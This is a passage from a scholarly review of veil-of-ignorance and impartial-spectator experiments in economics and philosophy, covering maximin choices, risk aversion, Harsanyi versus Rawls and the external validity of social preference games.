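Frohlich and Oppenheimer also argue that taking part in the decision matters. They imposed a guaranteed minimum on ten groups without any discussion and compared them with 11 groups that had chosen one. On a five-point scale, confidence in the rankings after the work averaged 3.67 in the groups with an imposed rule and 4.13 in the groups that had chosen it. Low producers improved over the three rounds when their group had chosen the rule, but not when it was imposed. The comparison is biased towards their argument, because the 11 groups had all chosen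 the principle, while the other ten probably included some that would have rejected it. A fairer comparison would impose the principle on some groups just after they had voted for it in private.

Groups sometimes chose rules for the laboratory that they would not want elsewhere. One group decided to share all its earnings equally, partly because everyone was spending the same amount of time in the room. Its members said they would never choose that rule for a larger society.

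People may also stand by an individual choice made behind the veil. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, had participants choose a rule for an AI assistant that would help a group harvest trees, where some members had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could maximise the group's harvest, mostly by helping on the dense fields, or give priority to the worst-off members. In five studies with 2,508 participants, those who did not know their position when choosing were more likely to give priority to the worst-off than those who did. They were also more likely to keep their choice after learning their position, when they had a self-interested reason to change it.

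The researchers found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain these choices, and that veiled participants mentioned fairness more often. A matching risk task would test the risk explanation more directly. The options also did not include a guaranteed minimum, so someone who would have preferred that compromise may have chosen to help the worst off instead.

### Voting instead of agreement

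A group can also decide without everyone agreeing. *Inequality, Life Expectancy, and the Intragenerational Redistribution Puzzle* (Krieger, Meemann and Traub, 2022) reports a pension experiment in which 250 people in Hamburg each chose how far to even out the benefits in their group of five before learning which benefit would be theirs. The group then applied the median choice. If the five chose 12, 20, 32, 40 and 68 percent, the group redistributed 32 percent.

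Under this rule, a person who wants complete equality can move the result towards it only as far as the middle of the group allows. In a separate session with 25 people, the researchers instead implemented one person's choice, drawn at random. Participants in that session chose more redistribution and chose complete equality more often. One session is too little to establish a difference between the rules, but it is a reason not to pool their results.

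In some versions, group members with low entitlements were more likely to receive nothing, representing the shorter lives of poorer people. Participants then redistributed less, even when the researchers compensated the group for the average loss that redistribution caused. Krieger and colleagues attribute this to weaker concern for people both poor and likely to die early. The veil did not prevent participants from discounting that position, even though they were as likely as anyone else to end up in it.

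### How often people choose maximin

Studies differ widely in how many people choose maximin, and two more help to show why. Johansson-Stenman, Carlsson and Daruvala (2002), in *Measuring Future Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standing*, asked people to choose between hypothetical societies. Carlsson, Gupta and Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance in India*, ran a similar experiment with Indian students. The maximin shares for these two studies, for Curtis and for a 1993 experiment by Mitchell and colleagues come from Hörisch.

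| Experiment | What was at stake | Who decided | Maximin choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtis | $3, divided after a test of skill | Individuals | 52% (13% with known scores) |
| Frohlich and Oppenheimer | Pay for a group of five | Groups | 1 of 81 groups |
| The same, rankings before the work | Nothing | Individuals | 5 of 105 people |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Nothing | Individuals | 65% to 83% |
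| Johansson-Stenman and colleagues | Income in hypothetical societies | Individuals | 19% |
| Carlsson and colleagues | Income in a society | Individuals | 20% |
| UCLA experiment | A share of the group's earnings | Individuals | Under 10% |
| Hörisch | A €12 pot that shrinks with each transfer | Individuals | 13.7% |

Differences in the cost of equality explain part of the spread in results. Dividing Curtis's $3 equally left the total unchanged, whereas Hörisch's participants had to give up a third of the pot for equality. But equality was also free at UCLA, and few students chose it. They could choose any rate from 0 to 1, so those who wanted some redistribution didn't have to choose full redistribution. Maximin will probably look more popular when participants have only a few, extreme options.

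Real money may matter too, since the highest shares come from Mitchell's unpaid experiment. But hypothetical choices alone don't produce such high shares, since the 19 percent for hypothetical societies is close to Hörisch's result with real money. Mitchell's participants were also required to take part, and their support for maximin varied with how strongly income in the imagined society depended on merit.

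Group decisions are not directly comparable with individual ones. If 13.7 percent of people favour maximin, the chance that five people picked at random all favour it is about 1 in 20,000. Even if 52 percent favour it, the chance is only about 4 percent. Discussion can change minds, but a unanimity rule will usually hide a minority view. The individual rankings are therefore more informative than the finding that one group out of 81 chose maximin, although the 105 students gave their rankings after a discussion or after the experimenters had imposed the rival principle.

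Risk aversion could still explain most of these choices, because only Hörisch ran a matching risk task. Carlsson and colleagues express their students' concern about inequality as a median coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 3. An entirely selfish person with that coefficient would choose about (4.6, 3.7) from the 12-unit pot, which is close to an equal split.

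## Comparing veiled choosers with impartial spectators

A spectator divides money between other people and is paid the same however the money is divided. If not knowing one's role makes a choice impartial, veiled choosers and spectators should divide the money alike. A difference between them does not prove that the veil fails to make choices impartial, though, because only veiled choosers bear the risk of being assigned the smaller share.

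Frignani and Ponti's γ, the dislike of a spread between two payoffs, shows how large a difference risk alone can make. For a spectator, γ would reflect only a view about how other people's payoffs should compare. If that view and the caution that people show in the risk task simply add up behind the veil, and the veil changes nothing else, then

γ (veil) = γ (risk task) + γ (spectator)

Their estimates of γ, 0.347 behind the veil and 0.316 in the risk task, would imply a γ of about 0.03 for spectators. In the 12-unit pot, passing money on is worthwhile if γ is above 1/3. The average veiled chooser would therefore pick (4, 4) and the average spectator (12, 0), even if the veil worked perfectly. Harsanyi would expect them to agree, because his impartial judge is equally cautious in both positions.

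### Three stakeholders and an outsider

Aguiar, Becker and Miller (2010), in *Whose impartiality?*, compared the two kinds of chooser with 192 students at a German university. Each group had three stakeholders and one outsider. An arbitrary procedure gave the stakeholders low, medium and high endowments, which were 0, 20 and 100 units in the most unequal of the 12 rounds (100 units were worth €10). Stakeholders knew the three amounts but not which was theirs. All four members proposed how to divide another 180 units among the three endowment positions, and the experimenters carried out one proposal, chosen at random.

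The stakeholders' endowments and the extra money always added up to 300 units, so any proposer could bring everyone to exactly 100 without reducing the total. In the most unequal round, equalizing meant giving 100 to the low position, 80 to the medium one and nothing to the high one.

*Whose Impartiality?* (2013), the published version, describes two kinds of outsider, detached observers and involved spectators. Detached observers always had an endowment of 40. Involved spectators went through the same arbitrary procedure as the stakeholders and knew which position they had drawn. This tested whether sharing the stakeholders' unfair start would create the sympathy that Adam Smith expected of an impartial spectator. Both kinds also earned a fixed 60 units for deciding.

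| | Proposals with exactly equal final payoffs | Inequality of final payoffs, compared with detached observers |
|---|---|---|
| Detached observers | 68% | |
| Veiled stakeholders | 57% | 45% higher |
| Involved spectators | 54% | 68% higher |

Aguiar and colleagues explain the stakeholders' result partly by attitudes to risk. Every division gives a veiled stakeholder 100 units on average, so a cautious stakeholder divides equally, while one who likes risk gives more to the high position. Participants rated their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Stakeholders with higher ratings proposed significantly more unequal divisions, but outsiders' ratings did not significantly predict their choices.

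Risk may well be the reason, but this contrast is weak evidence for it. In the model of whether people departed from equality, one extra point on the risk scale had an effect of 0.169 for stakeholders, 0.141 for involved spectators and 0.114 for detached observers. The outsiders' effects are insignificant largely because the data include 156 stakeholders but only 42 of each kind of outsider. Outsiders bore no risk, so if their risk ratings have nearly as large an effect, people who call themselves risk takers may simply tolerate more inequality. A paid risk task with the same 12 rounds would have been a better test.

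The outsiders' pay may also have influenced their choices. A detached observer earned 40 + 60 = 100 units, the same as each stakeholder received from an equal division. An observer with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, who compares each stakeholder's payoff with their own, would therefore divide equally even with no view about fairness among the stakeholders. An involved spectator in the high position earned 160 units in the most unequal round. As long as nobody gets more than 160, every division leaves the same total gap between this spectator and the stakeholders, so a spectator with the same preferences would have no reason to equalise.

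Aguiar and colleagues attribute the involved spectators' choices to favouritism. Among unequal proposals, low-endowed spectators gave the low-endowed stakeholder about 20 units more than detached observers did. The corresponding differences were about 18 units for the medium position and about 7 for the high position. In the regression, only the effect for the low position was significant at the 5 percent level.

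### Two experiments that later papers describe differently

Later papers give conflicting descriptions of two experiments by the economist Stefan Traub and his co-authors. In the first, reported in *Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding* (2005), Traub, Seidl and colleagues had people judge income distributions both as someone who would receive one of the incomes and as an umpire with no stake. People knew the odds in one scenario but not in the other.

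| | Average change when people became umpires | More averse to inequality | Less averse | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown odds | Less averse to inequality | A quarter | About half | A quarter |
| Known odds | More averse to inequality | About half | A quarter | A quarter |

Aguiar and colleagues report that umpires were less averse to inequality than people with a stake, and Heufer and colleagues report that they were more averse. The first account fits the scenario with unknown odds, and the second fits the one with known odds. The veil procedure has known odds, so the second result is the relevant comparison. The reversal is easy to understand if people with a stake guard against the worst position when they cannot estimate the odds, as Rawls argued they should, since umpires have no position of their own to protect.

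For the second experiment, Traub, Seidl and Schmidt (2008, published 2009), in *An Experimental Study on Individual Choice, Social Welfare, and Social Preferences*, recruited 252 students in Hannover. Each student ranked 12 distributions of income among five positions under one of four conditions. For each condition, the experimenters then drew two distributions and paid out the incomes from the one the student had ranked higher, divided by 1,000, in euros. They paid only one group of five per condition, an average of about €37 each.

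The table gives the average score of three distributions, from 0 for last place to 11 for first:

| Condition | Whom a ranking paid | 30,000 for everyone | 20,000 to 40,000 in equal steps | 0, 30,000, 40,000, 125,000 and 125,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | The person ranking | 6.22 | 4.78 | 6.43 |
| Individual choice | The person ranking | 5.55 | 6.45 | 3.37 |
| Veil procedure | That person and four others | 3.16 | 8.07 | 1.20 |
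| Spectator | Five others | 5.30 | 6.03 | 4.02 |

The first two conditions differ only in wording. In the lottery condition the instructions described prizes and never mentioned incomes or society.

Traub and colleagues conclude that planners with a stake were generally more averse to inequality than uninvolved planners. Heufer and colleagues report the opposite about the same experiment, and Hey and Pasca (2009), in *Inferring Social Preferences over Income Distributions through Axioms*, report no significant difference. Veiled planners ranked both complete equality and the most unequal distribution much lower than spectators did, so the scores don't show that either group was simply more averse to inequality. All three differences between veiled planners and spectators in the table are significant.

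The pairwise comparisons also gave mixed results. When the two distributions differed only by a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one that left their order unchanged, spectators preferred the more equal distribution 62 percent of the time and veiled planners 46 percent. When the more equal distribution had a smaller total, veiled planners preferred it 64 percent of the time and spectators 55 percent, but this difference was not significant.

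Some features of the design could have affected the two groups differently. The planner whose ranking counted had to stand in front of the class, and an uninvolved planner did this for no pay. The researchers added the lottery condition a year later.

### Outside planners and outside judges

Hey and Pasca asked participants to choose principles instead of distributions. A computer generated 100 ways of dividing €150 among ten people and used the principles of one participant, the planner, to choose a division. In one treatment the planner was among the ten, and in the other the planner was an eleventh person who received a flat €15. Of the principles that people applied, 61.8 percent favoured equality when the planner had a stake in the division and 71.0 percent when the planner did not.

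The difference is modest, and each participant contributed several principles over three repetitions, so the percentages are based on less independent evidence than they appear to be. The principle people applied first favoured equality 60 percent of the time when they had a stake and 67 percent when they did not. As in the experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, an outsider's pay was the same as an equal share of the pot, which may have led outsiders to see that amount as the natural one.

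In *To be or not to be involved*, Amiel, Cowell and Gaertner (2009) used a questionnaire to compare an outside judge with a person who has an equal chance of each position. They found systematic differences that held across respondents' cultural backgrounds. According to Aguiar and colleagues, the outside judges were more willing to accept policies that moved income from the poor to the rich. In this study, the involved people were more egalitarian. They risked no money, but they imagined living in a society where they might be poor, which gives more reason for caution than the chance of losing a few euros.

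Hong, Ding and Yao (2015), in *Individual social welfare preferences*, studied only spectators. A working paper that appears to describe the same experiment, *Too Costly to Correct* (2010), gives the design. Students in Beijing divided 20 budgets between two other people, at prices of equality from 1 to about 10. Each student earned a fixed amount that the experimenters revealed only at the end, so that students could not compare it with the others' payoffs. This avoids the problem with the €15 payment.

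The planners varied widely, but Heufer and colleagues found that about 60 percent leaned towards efficiency, meaning that they spent a smaller share of the budget on the disadvantaged person as the price of giving to that person rose. This corresponds to a coefficient of relative risk aversion, ρ, below 1. The typical student in Xiamen had a ρ of 1.04 when gambling for themselves. The planners in Beijing therefore seem to have tolerated slightly more inequality among strangers than the Xiamen students tolerated risk, but the samples and instructions differ too much for more than a rough comparison.

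Spectators' choices are an imperfect measure of fairness preferences. At a price of 1, when equality cost nothing, 56 of the 157 planners in Beijing chose an unequal division, though 24 of them gave the disadvantaged person at least 40 percent. Detached observers in the three-stakeholder experiment also chose unequal payoffs in 32 percent of decisions. Some may have thought unequal shares were fair, but people whose own pay is fixed also have little reason to decide carefully.

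### Whether impartiality needs more information

The economist James Konow argues that spectators should decide, because a person without a stake needs no veil and can know all the relevant facts. In his view, missing facts make a judgment worse. For example, someone dividing money between a careful worker and a careless one should know which worker was careful.

Konow tests this with quasi-spectators, his term for real third parties who have no significant stake and know the case well. In *The Moral High Ground* (2008), he found that spectators' views were unbiased and that relevant information reduced stakeholders' bias to insignificance. Irrelevant information reduced the bias without eliminating it. Relevant information also increased agreement among spectators and among stakeholders. According to Aguiar and colleagues, Konow counts information as relevant if it significantly shifts spectators'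 average judgment.

A defender of the veil can accept much of Konow's argument. A laboratory veil needs to hide only which share the chooser will get. The experimenter can still tell the chooser that one position belongs to someone who worked for ten minutes and the other to someone who worked for six. Konow's argument is thus stronger against Rawls's thick veil, which hides far more, than against the veil procedure.

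The defender can also question the definition of relevance. If spectators share a prejudice, information that triggers it will shift their average judgment and so count as relevant. Aguiar and colleagues mention a 2006 French law that required companies with more than 50 employees to accept anonymous CVs. Hiding an applicant's name can make a decision fairer even when the recruiter has nothing personal to gain from preferring one applicant. Because spectators can share a prejudice, their agreement does not prove that they are impartial. The involved spectators knew more about their own position than the veiled stakeholders did, and they used that knowledge to favour people like themselves.

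*Natural and Artificial Impartiality* describes the usual assumption in political philosophy that only the participants in a scheme of cooperation should decide how it runs. Because participants are biased, they have to imagine an impartial perspective, and Rawls's original position is the classic example. This view gives a reason to prefer the veil even if spectators judge better, but that reason doesn't apply to an experimenter who only wants to measure what people think is fair.

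### Imagining the veil

Some researchers ask people to imagine that they do not know their position, without holding a draw that could affect them. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported seven experiments of this kind with 6,261 participants. People first asked themselves what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be, then responded to an ordinary version of the same dilemma. Those who had imagined the veil chose the greater good more often in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real donation to one of two charities.

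Suppose that killing one person would save five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving if the killing goes ahead, and a 1 in 6 chance if it doesn't. Caution doesn't affect this choice, because there are only two outcomes and anyone who wants to live prefers the better chance. The person judging the ordinary dilemma is already a spectator, so risk cannot explain why the spectator's view differs from the veiled one. The researchers also ruled out anchoring, reasoning about probabilities and general perspective-taking as explanations.

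Whether the veiled answer is more impartial or just more utilitarian is a moral question. Someone who thinks people have a right not to be killed to benefit others will say the veil hides the reason that matters, which is that one person would be used to save the rest. A self-interested chooser behind the veil has no reason to respect that right unless doing so improves their own prospects.

In 2021, Huang, Greene, Bazerman and two colleagues used the method again to study the allocation of ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic. In a study and its replication, asking people to imagine that they did not know their own age made them more willing to give younger patients priority. Older participants, who had opposed this policy, came to favour it. This is good evidence that the exercise can reduce self-serving bias, though it comes from the same research group.

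Imagining the veil need not make people's choices more alike. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments* (Kurschilgen 2023), dictators made 36 choices in which they could give up 10 tokens to raise or lower the recipient's income. Some participants first stated what they thought was morally right, before they knew whether they would be dictators or recipients. These participants were 92 percent more willing to sacrifice money in the game, and their choices were 33 percent more polarised. Of the dictators, 47 percent held moral opinions that favoured efficiency, 18 percent followed Rawls, 18 percent favoured equality and 14 percent thought it right to be selfish. Men moved towards efficiency and women towards equality.

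Kurschilgen had predicted this with a simple model. A person's choice is a weighted average of the most profitable action, what other people do and the person's own moral ideal. If the weights are s, n and m, the distance between two people's choices is

m / (s + n + m) × the distance between their ideals

With weights of 2, 1 and 1, two people whose ideals are 10 units apart choose actions 2.5 units apart. If reflection doubles m, the weight on a person's own ideal, the distance rises to 4 because selfishness, which pulls their choices together, has less relative influence. Telling dictators what most earlier dictators had chosen made no significant difference.

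Giving an opinion cost participants nothing and put nobody at risk, so this experiment does not test the veil procedure. It also does not show that ignorance of the role mattered, because the control group was not asked for a moral opinion. Asking some participants the same question after they learned their role would separate the effect of the veil from that of moral reflection. The wording may matter too, since Marcon and colleagues' early question about students' own claims did not make the students less selfish.

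### Telling risk from partiality

Risk explains much of the disagreement between veiled choosers and spectators, but its effect depends on whether equality reduces the total payoff. When the total is fixed, caution and fairness are both reasons to choose equal payoffs, so veiled choosers choose less equality than spectators only if some of them like to gamble or trust their luck. That fits the results of Aguiar and colleagues and of Hey and Pasca. When equality reduces the total, caution leads veiled choosers to choose more equality than spectators do, as in the second set of pairs in Hannover, though that difference could be due to chance. The effect of unknown odds in the 2005 experiment also applies only to people with a stake. An experimenter can allow for all of these differences with a matching risk task.

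The low ranking of complete equality in Hannover is harder for defenders of the veil to explain. Complete equality scored 6.22 in the lottery condition, where only caution mattered, and 5.30 among spectators, for whom only fairness mattered. Veiled planners had both reasons to like it, yet they gave it 3.16. Traub and colleagues suggest that these planners wanted a distribution equal enough for others to accept but unequal enough to let them come out ahead. If so, the veil did not remove all partiality. The result comes from 61 students who knew they might have to stand in front of their classmates, so it needs replication before it counts heavily against the method.

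Polarised moral opinions are evidence against Rawls's expectation that people behind a veil would agree, but they don't show that any one person's choice is partial, because two impartial people can weigh equality and efficiency differently. The dilemma about killing one person to save five raises a more basic objection, since no risk task can remove the disagreement. This objection matters less when people divide a windfall, to which neither has a prior right, than when a decision would take something from someone.

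To use spectators as a check on the veil, an experimenter should have the same people make risk choices, veiled choices and spectator choices over the same budgets, in random order. Equality should be free in at least one budget and costly in several. Subjects should not learn their pay as spectators until the end. If their risk choices and spectator choices together predict their veiled choices, the veil has added only risk. If they consistently choose less equality behind the veil than either their risk choices or their spectator choices imply, the likely reason is that they hope to come out ahead.

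## What veiled choices can show about distributive ethics

Even after accounting for caution and finding no sign of partiality, a researcher knows only what people chose. Using the choice as evidence about justice requires inferring first that people think the chosen division is just, and then that it is just. Most objections concern the first inference. The second depends on whether people's opinions can support a moral theory.

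### Prudence and moral judgment

Someone who picks (8, 2) from the 12-unit pot may just be choosing the gamble they most want to take. A choice can ignore personal facts and still have nothing to do with morality. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person picks an accountant on friends' recommendations, ignoring the candidates' gender and age. The person is impartial in those respects but acts purely out of self-interest.

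The risk task partly addresses this objection by separating out the chooser's own caution. Harsanyi thinks the part of the choice that caution explains is also a moral judgment, but his critics disagree.

The critics argue that taking from one person to benefit another differs from gambling with one's own prospects. Rawls complained that utilitarianism takes a way of choosing that suits a single person and applies it to a whole society, and so overlooks that people lead separate lives. When someone has a painful operation to avoid worse pain later, the person who suffers the pain also gets the benefit. But if Anna and Ben receive (12, 0), Anna's 12 units do not compensate Ben for getting nothing.

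The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested another way to imagine impartiality in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He proposed that we suppose we will live all the lives concerned, each as a separate life, rather than have a chance of living one of them. A gain in one life then can't make up for a loss in another.

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that, say, a million people are watching. A self-interested chooser with an equal chance of being anyone has about one chance in a million of being Jones, and might let the match continue. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

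Harsanyi argued that the chooser's motive doesn't matter, because an equal chance of being anyone makes even a selfish person weigh everyone's interests equally. In a 1975 reply to Rawls, he argued that giving absolute priority to the worst off is less impartial than this. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off, and Harsanyi found this unacceptable.

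Scanlon could accept the verdict without accepting the argument for it, since the healthy patient has far more to lose. Scanlon's and Harsanyi's approaches lead to different verdicts when small benefits to many people outweigh, in total, one person's serious loss. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that football fans accept a small risk of injury whenever they drive to a match. But they accept that risk for themselves, whereas the viewers would be imposing harm on someone who is already suffering.

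In the laboratory the stakes are low and the draw is fair, so the loser has little to complain about, although the stranger never agreed to the gamble. Traub and colleagues also concluded from the rankings they collected in Hannover that people's attitudes to risk do not adequately reflect their attitudes to inequality. A veiled choice is still good evidence of the risks someone would accept for themselves and a stranger together, and a difference between that choice and their choice in the risk task is evidence that the stranger's payoff matters to them. But neither the choice nor the difference shows that they think the loser has no fair complaint.

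### Whether an egalitarian should accept the veil

An egalitarian may agree that people choosing behind a veil of ignorance are impartial and still deny that their choices define justice. The economist John Roemer argues this in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*. He adds information and one further axiom to Harsanyi's argument, derives a single rule for ranking distributions, and shows that following the rule would move resources away from disabled people.

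Suppose Anna has a disability, so any sum of money gives her half as much utility as it gives Ben. Her utility is the square root of her euros, and Ben's is twice the square root of his. A chooser with €12 to divide and an even chance of being either person maximizes expected utility by giving Ben €9.60 and Anna €2.40. Anna gets €3.60 less than under an equal split because her disability reduces the utility she gets from money.

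The result depends on the chooser's rule as well as on the veil. Someone who maximised the lower of the two utilities would reverse the amounts and give Anna €9.60. The philosopher Michael Moehler similarly argues that the veil does not generally lead to conclusions that deny priority to the worse off, and that it expresses essentially the same impartiality as Kant's ethics, according to the abstract quoted in Virginia Tech's *Michael Moehler Publishes on Impartiality and Prioritarianism* (2016). Roemer's argument is therefore stronger against Harsanyi's version of the veil than against the veil in general.

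In *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, Bruner and Lindauer (2020) tested whether people with egalitarian views reject the veil. They asked participants to rank principles of distribution and also descriptions of the situation in which people should choose such principles. If egalitarians saw the veil as a threat to their views, the two rankings should be related, but they found no robust relationship. They also concluded that no single choice situation could play the role that social contract theorists had hoped for. In *What experiments can teach us about justice and impartiality*, Allard and Cova report that participants showed no marked preference between the veil and an impartial spectator as a way for a society to choose its principles.

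These results are mildly reassuring because they suggest that people don't support the veil merely to get the principles they already favour. But people may not have worked out which principles each procedure leads to. An egalitarian who read Roemer's argument might rank the veil lower afterwards.

The veil also looks less neutral when the options include more of Rawls's principles. Bruner's *Decisions behind the veil* offered participants fair equality of opportunity, which earlier experiments had left out. Participants widely supported both this principle and utilitarianism, but gave utilitarianism strict priority, turning to equality of opportunity only after satisfying it. Rawls ranked the two the other way round. A utilitarian could read this result as a correction to Rawls, while an egalitarian could blame the test. The result can't settle which reading is right, because the two sides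 disagree about whether the test is a good one.

A veiled choice gives people a reason to revise their principles if they already accept the veil as the right test. Otherwise, it should count for them only where other methods, such as asking spectators, give the same answer. Roemer's objection doesn't apply to laboratory choices because the two positions differ only in money, but for the same reason these choices don't show how people would treat someone who needs more.

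### Need, desert and responsibility

In most veil experiments, neither person has earned the money or needs it more than the other, as far as the chooser knows. Everyday judgments about justice depend heavily on such facts. In a 1999 survey of about 30,000 people in 24 European countries, which Allard and Cova cite, 90 percent agreed that a just society must guarantee basic needs, 81 percent that it must recognise merit, and 65 percent that it must eliminate large income inequalities.

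Allard and Cova's experiments show that need can matter separately from merit and equality. They described an imaginary society in which better-paid jobs required more effort and talent and contributed more to society. Basic needs cost $1,400 a month, but the minimum wage was $1,000. Between 58 and 66 percent of participants raised the minimum wage, many of them to $1,450, just enough to cover basic needs. When a welfare system reduced the cost of basic needs to $200, between 36 and 50 percent still raised the minimum wage. Around 40 percent raised it even when it started at $3,000. Those participants seem to have cared about the size of the pay gap itself, although most of those who raised the wage stopped short of the maximum.

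The reasons for a person's poverty matter too. In an experiment by Lisa Farwell and Bernard Weiner (2000), Americans divided charity money between someone who had lost their job through lack of effort and someone whose company had gone bankrupt. Liberals and conservatives both gave less to the first person, and the two groups treated the second equally well.

More recent evidence points the same way. *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Americans from the top and bottom fifths of the income distribution could transfer money from an entrepreneur earning over $100,000 to someone earning under $10,000. Both groups transferred less if the poorer person worked fewer than six hours a day, and this mattered more than any other fact about either person that the researchers varied. In their review of the wider literature, Grimalda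 and colleagues classify 38.7 percent of people as wanting to equalise opportunities, 35.2 percent as wanting no redistribution and 25.6 percent as wanting to equalise outcomes.

A defender of the veil can reply that leaving out need and desert is deliberate. To measure how people treat others with equal claims, an experimenter has to remove reasons for treating them differently. The experimenter can also add those reasons back, as in the experiments with earned money.

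Veiled choices reveal people's wider views on distribution only if people weigh equality the same way once other reasons are present, and the evidence suggests that many do not. Allard and Cova conclude that equality serves mostly as a baseline for people who are equally deserving, and that desert usually outweighs it. They also describe support for the needy as conditional on deservingness. Someone who strongly prefers equality in a windfall experiment could therefore still accept large inequalities in wages. Veiled choices can show how people would divide money between strangers when neither has a special claim to it.

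### Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory

If laboratory choices reflect people's views about distribution, they should help predict what people give to charity and which policies they support. Most studies that test this use choices by people who know which share is theirs, so they provide only indirect evidence about the veil procedure.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), in *On the external validity of social preference games*, found that people's choices in several games poorly explained both their behaviour in the field and their past behaviour. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people.

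Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, tested whether a more realistic game would do better. They recruited 440 people at a Spanish university, most of whom played one or two versions of the dictator game. A few days later, the participants received €15 in cash for their time and walked through a square where a collector asked them to donate to charity. Weeks afterwards, they received an email inviting them to look at volunteering opportunities.

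| Version of the game | Correlation with donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Another student receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives the money | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A charity receives money the participant has earned | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, with a collector present | 0.65 | 0.03 |

The ordinary dictator game explained 4 percent of the variation in donations, and the most realistic version explained 43 percent. Most of the improvement came from having participants earn the money. Making the game more like a street collection did not help predict volunteering, and the correlation between donating and volunteering was 0.02. A veiled choice about a windfall is probably a poor predictor of any one act of generosity.

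Repeated choices may be a better guide than a single choice to how people behave over time. Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, recorded people's helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but did much better when the researchers combined several acts and several rounds. This favours designs such as the one in Xiamen, with 40 choices per task, over Hörisch's single choice.

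Large population studies have found clearer links with political views. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality aversion predicts support for public and private redistribution*, had about 9,000 Danish adults make 20 choices about dividing money with a stranger. They linked these choices to tax records of charitable donations and to a survey question about whether the government should do more to reduce income differences. The table compares the people most and least averse to each kind of inequality, allowing for income, education, attitudes to risk and other factors:

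| | Support for government redistribution | Donated to humanitarian aid |
|---|---|---|
| Most averse to being ahead | 9.5 to 10 points higher | 8 points higher |
| Most averse to being behind | 9.5 to 10 points higher | 5.5 points lower |

Epper and colleagues had predicted the opposite signs for donations. A donation narrows the gap with poorer people but widens the gap with richer people, so someone who hates being behind should donate less. A general wish to appear generous could not easily produce this pattern.

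Veiled choices reflect α and β only in combination. If the two effects in the table add up, the people most averse to both kinds of inequality would be about 20 points more likely to support redistribution than those least averse to both, but only 2.5 points more likely to donate. We should therefore expect veiled choices to predict political views better than charity. A study that linked a veil procedure and a risk task to the same Danish records could test this.

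In *Social Preferences and Redistributive Politics*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) asked a broadly representative Swiss sample about four policies close or identical to proposals in national votes, including a minimum wage and a cap on the ratio between the highest and lowest pay in a company. They used people's choices about money to classify them as inequality-averse, altruistic or selfish. Altruistic people help those worse off but won't pay to reduce a richer person's income. Among people with above-median incomes, inequality-averse people supported redistribution more than selfish people did by 0.57 standard deviations, and altruistic people did so by 0.43.

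Several checks support these findings. People's answers matched the regional pattern of actual votes quite well, and two years later, those who had supported redistribution were much more willing to donate to organisations campaigning for it. The types did not predict support for a proposal unrelated to distribution, so they did not just reflect general interest in politics.

Epper and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Measuring Hearts and Minds*, estimated α and β for 502 American adults and found a much weaker link. Together, these parameters explained only 1.5 percent of the variation in support for redistribution and 2 percent of the variation in whether people volunteered. Dislike of being ahead was associated with support for redistribution, but dislike of being behind was not, unlike in Denmark. About 36 percent of the Americans were predominantly selfish, compared with roughly 15 percent of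 the Swiss.

Researchers disagree about how well social preference games predict behavior outside the laboratory. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, report that laboratory and field evidence converge on several subjects, including distributive politics. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, consider the issue largely unresolved, partly because researchers rarely agree in advance on what a game should predict. Of 52 papers that used such games in leading economics journals, 34 mentioned real-world settings, which ranged from household bargaining and tipping to military action. A researcher who can pick the setting after seeing the results can easily explain away a failure or claim a success.

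The two views are partly compatible, because groups can differ substantially on average even when one person's choices predict little about that person. Given the Danish and Swiss findings, it is reasonable to expect populations with a stronger taste for equality in the laboratory to support more redistribution, other things being equal. The findings don't justify inferring an individual's politics from a veiled choice or applying one country's percentages to another. Even with these findings, wording can still change how often the same people choose selfishly.

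### From what people think to what is just

Even if researchers solved all these problems and showed that almost everyone considers a certain division just, a moral philosopher might reply that almost everyone could be wrong. Slavery was unjust even when majorities approved of it.

Allard and Cova argue that the findings are still relevant, starting from Rawls's own method. In a 1974 essay, Rawls described the first task of moral theory as working out the structure of people's moral views, which he called "a kind of psychology". The theorist then compares these views with rival theories and the arguments for them, and asks which principles people would accept after considering the alternatives. Rawls called the result wide reflective equilibrium. Experiments can contribute to the first task, especially because people's views differ and a philosopher's own intuitions may be unusual.

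Some philosophers hold that only human actions and their consequences can be unjust, which would limit what a government owes to victims of natural misfortune. If they base this on the ordinary meaning of "unjust", evidence about how other people use the word can undermine their argument. Allard and Cova asked people about a fatal illness that strikes one young adult in a hundred. When the illness was genetic and had no cure, 66 percent described the situation as unfair. When a cure existed but society had decided that it was too expensive, 95 percent did.

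Another argument is that if a theory of justice is meant to help people who disagree live together, citizens must be able to accept its premises. Learning which principles they find acceptable is then part of political philosophy, even for someone who believes the correct answer doesn't depend on opinion.

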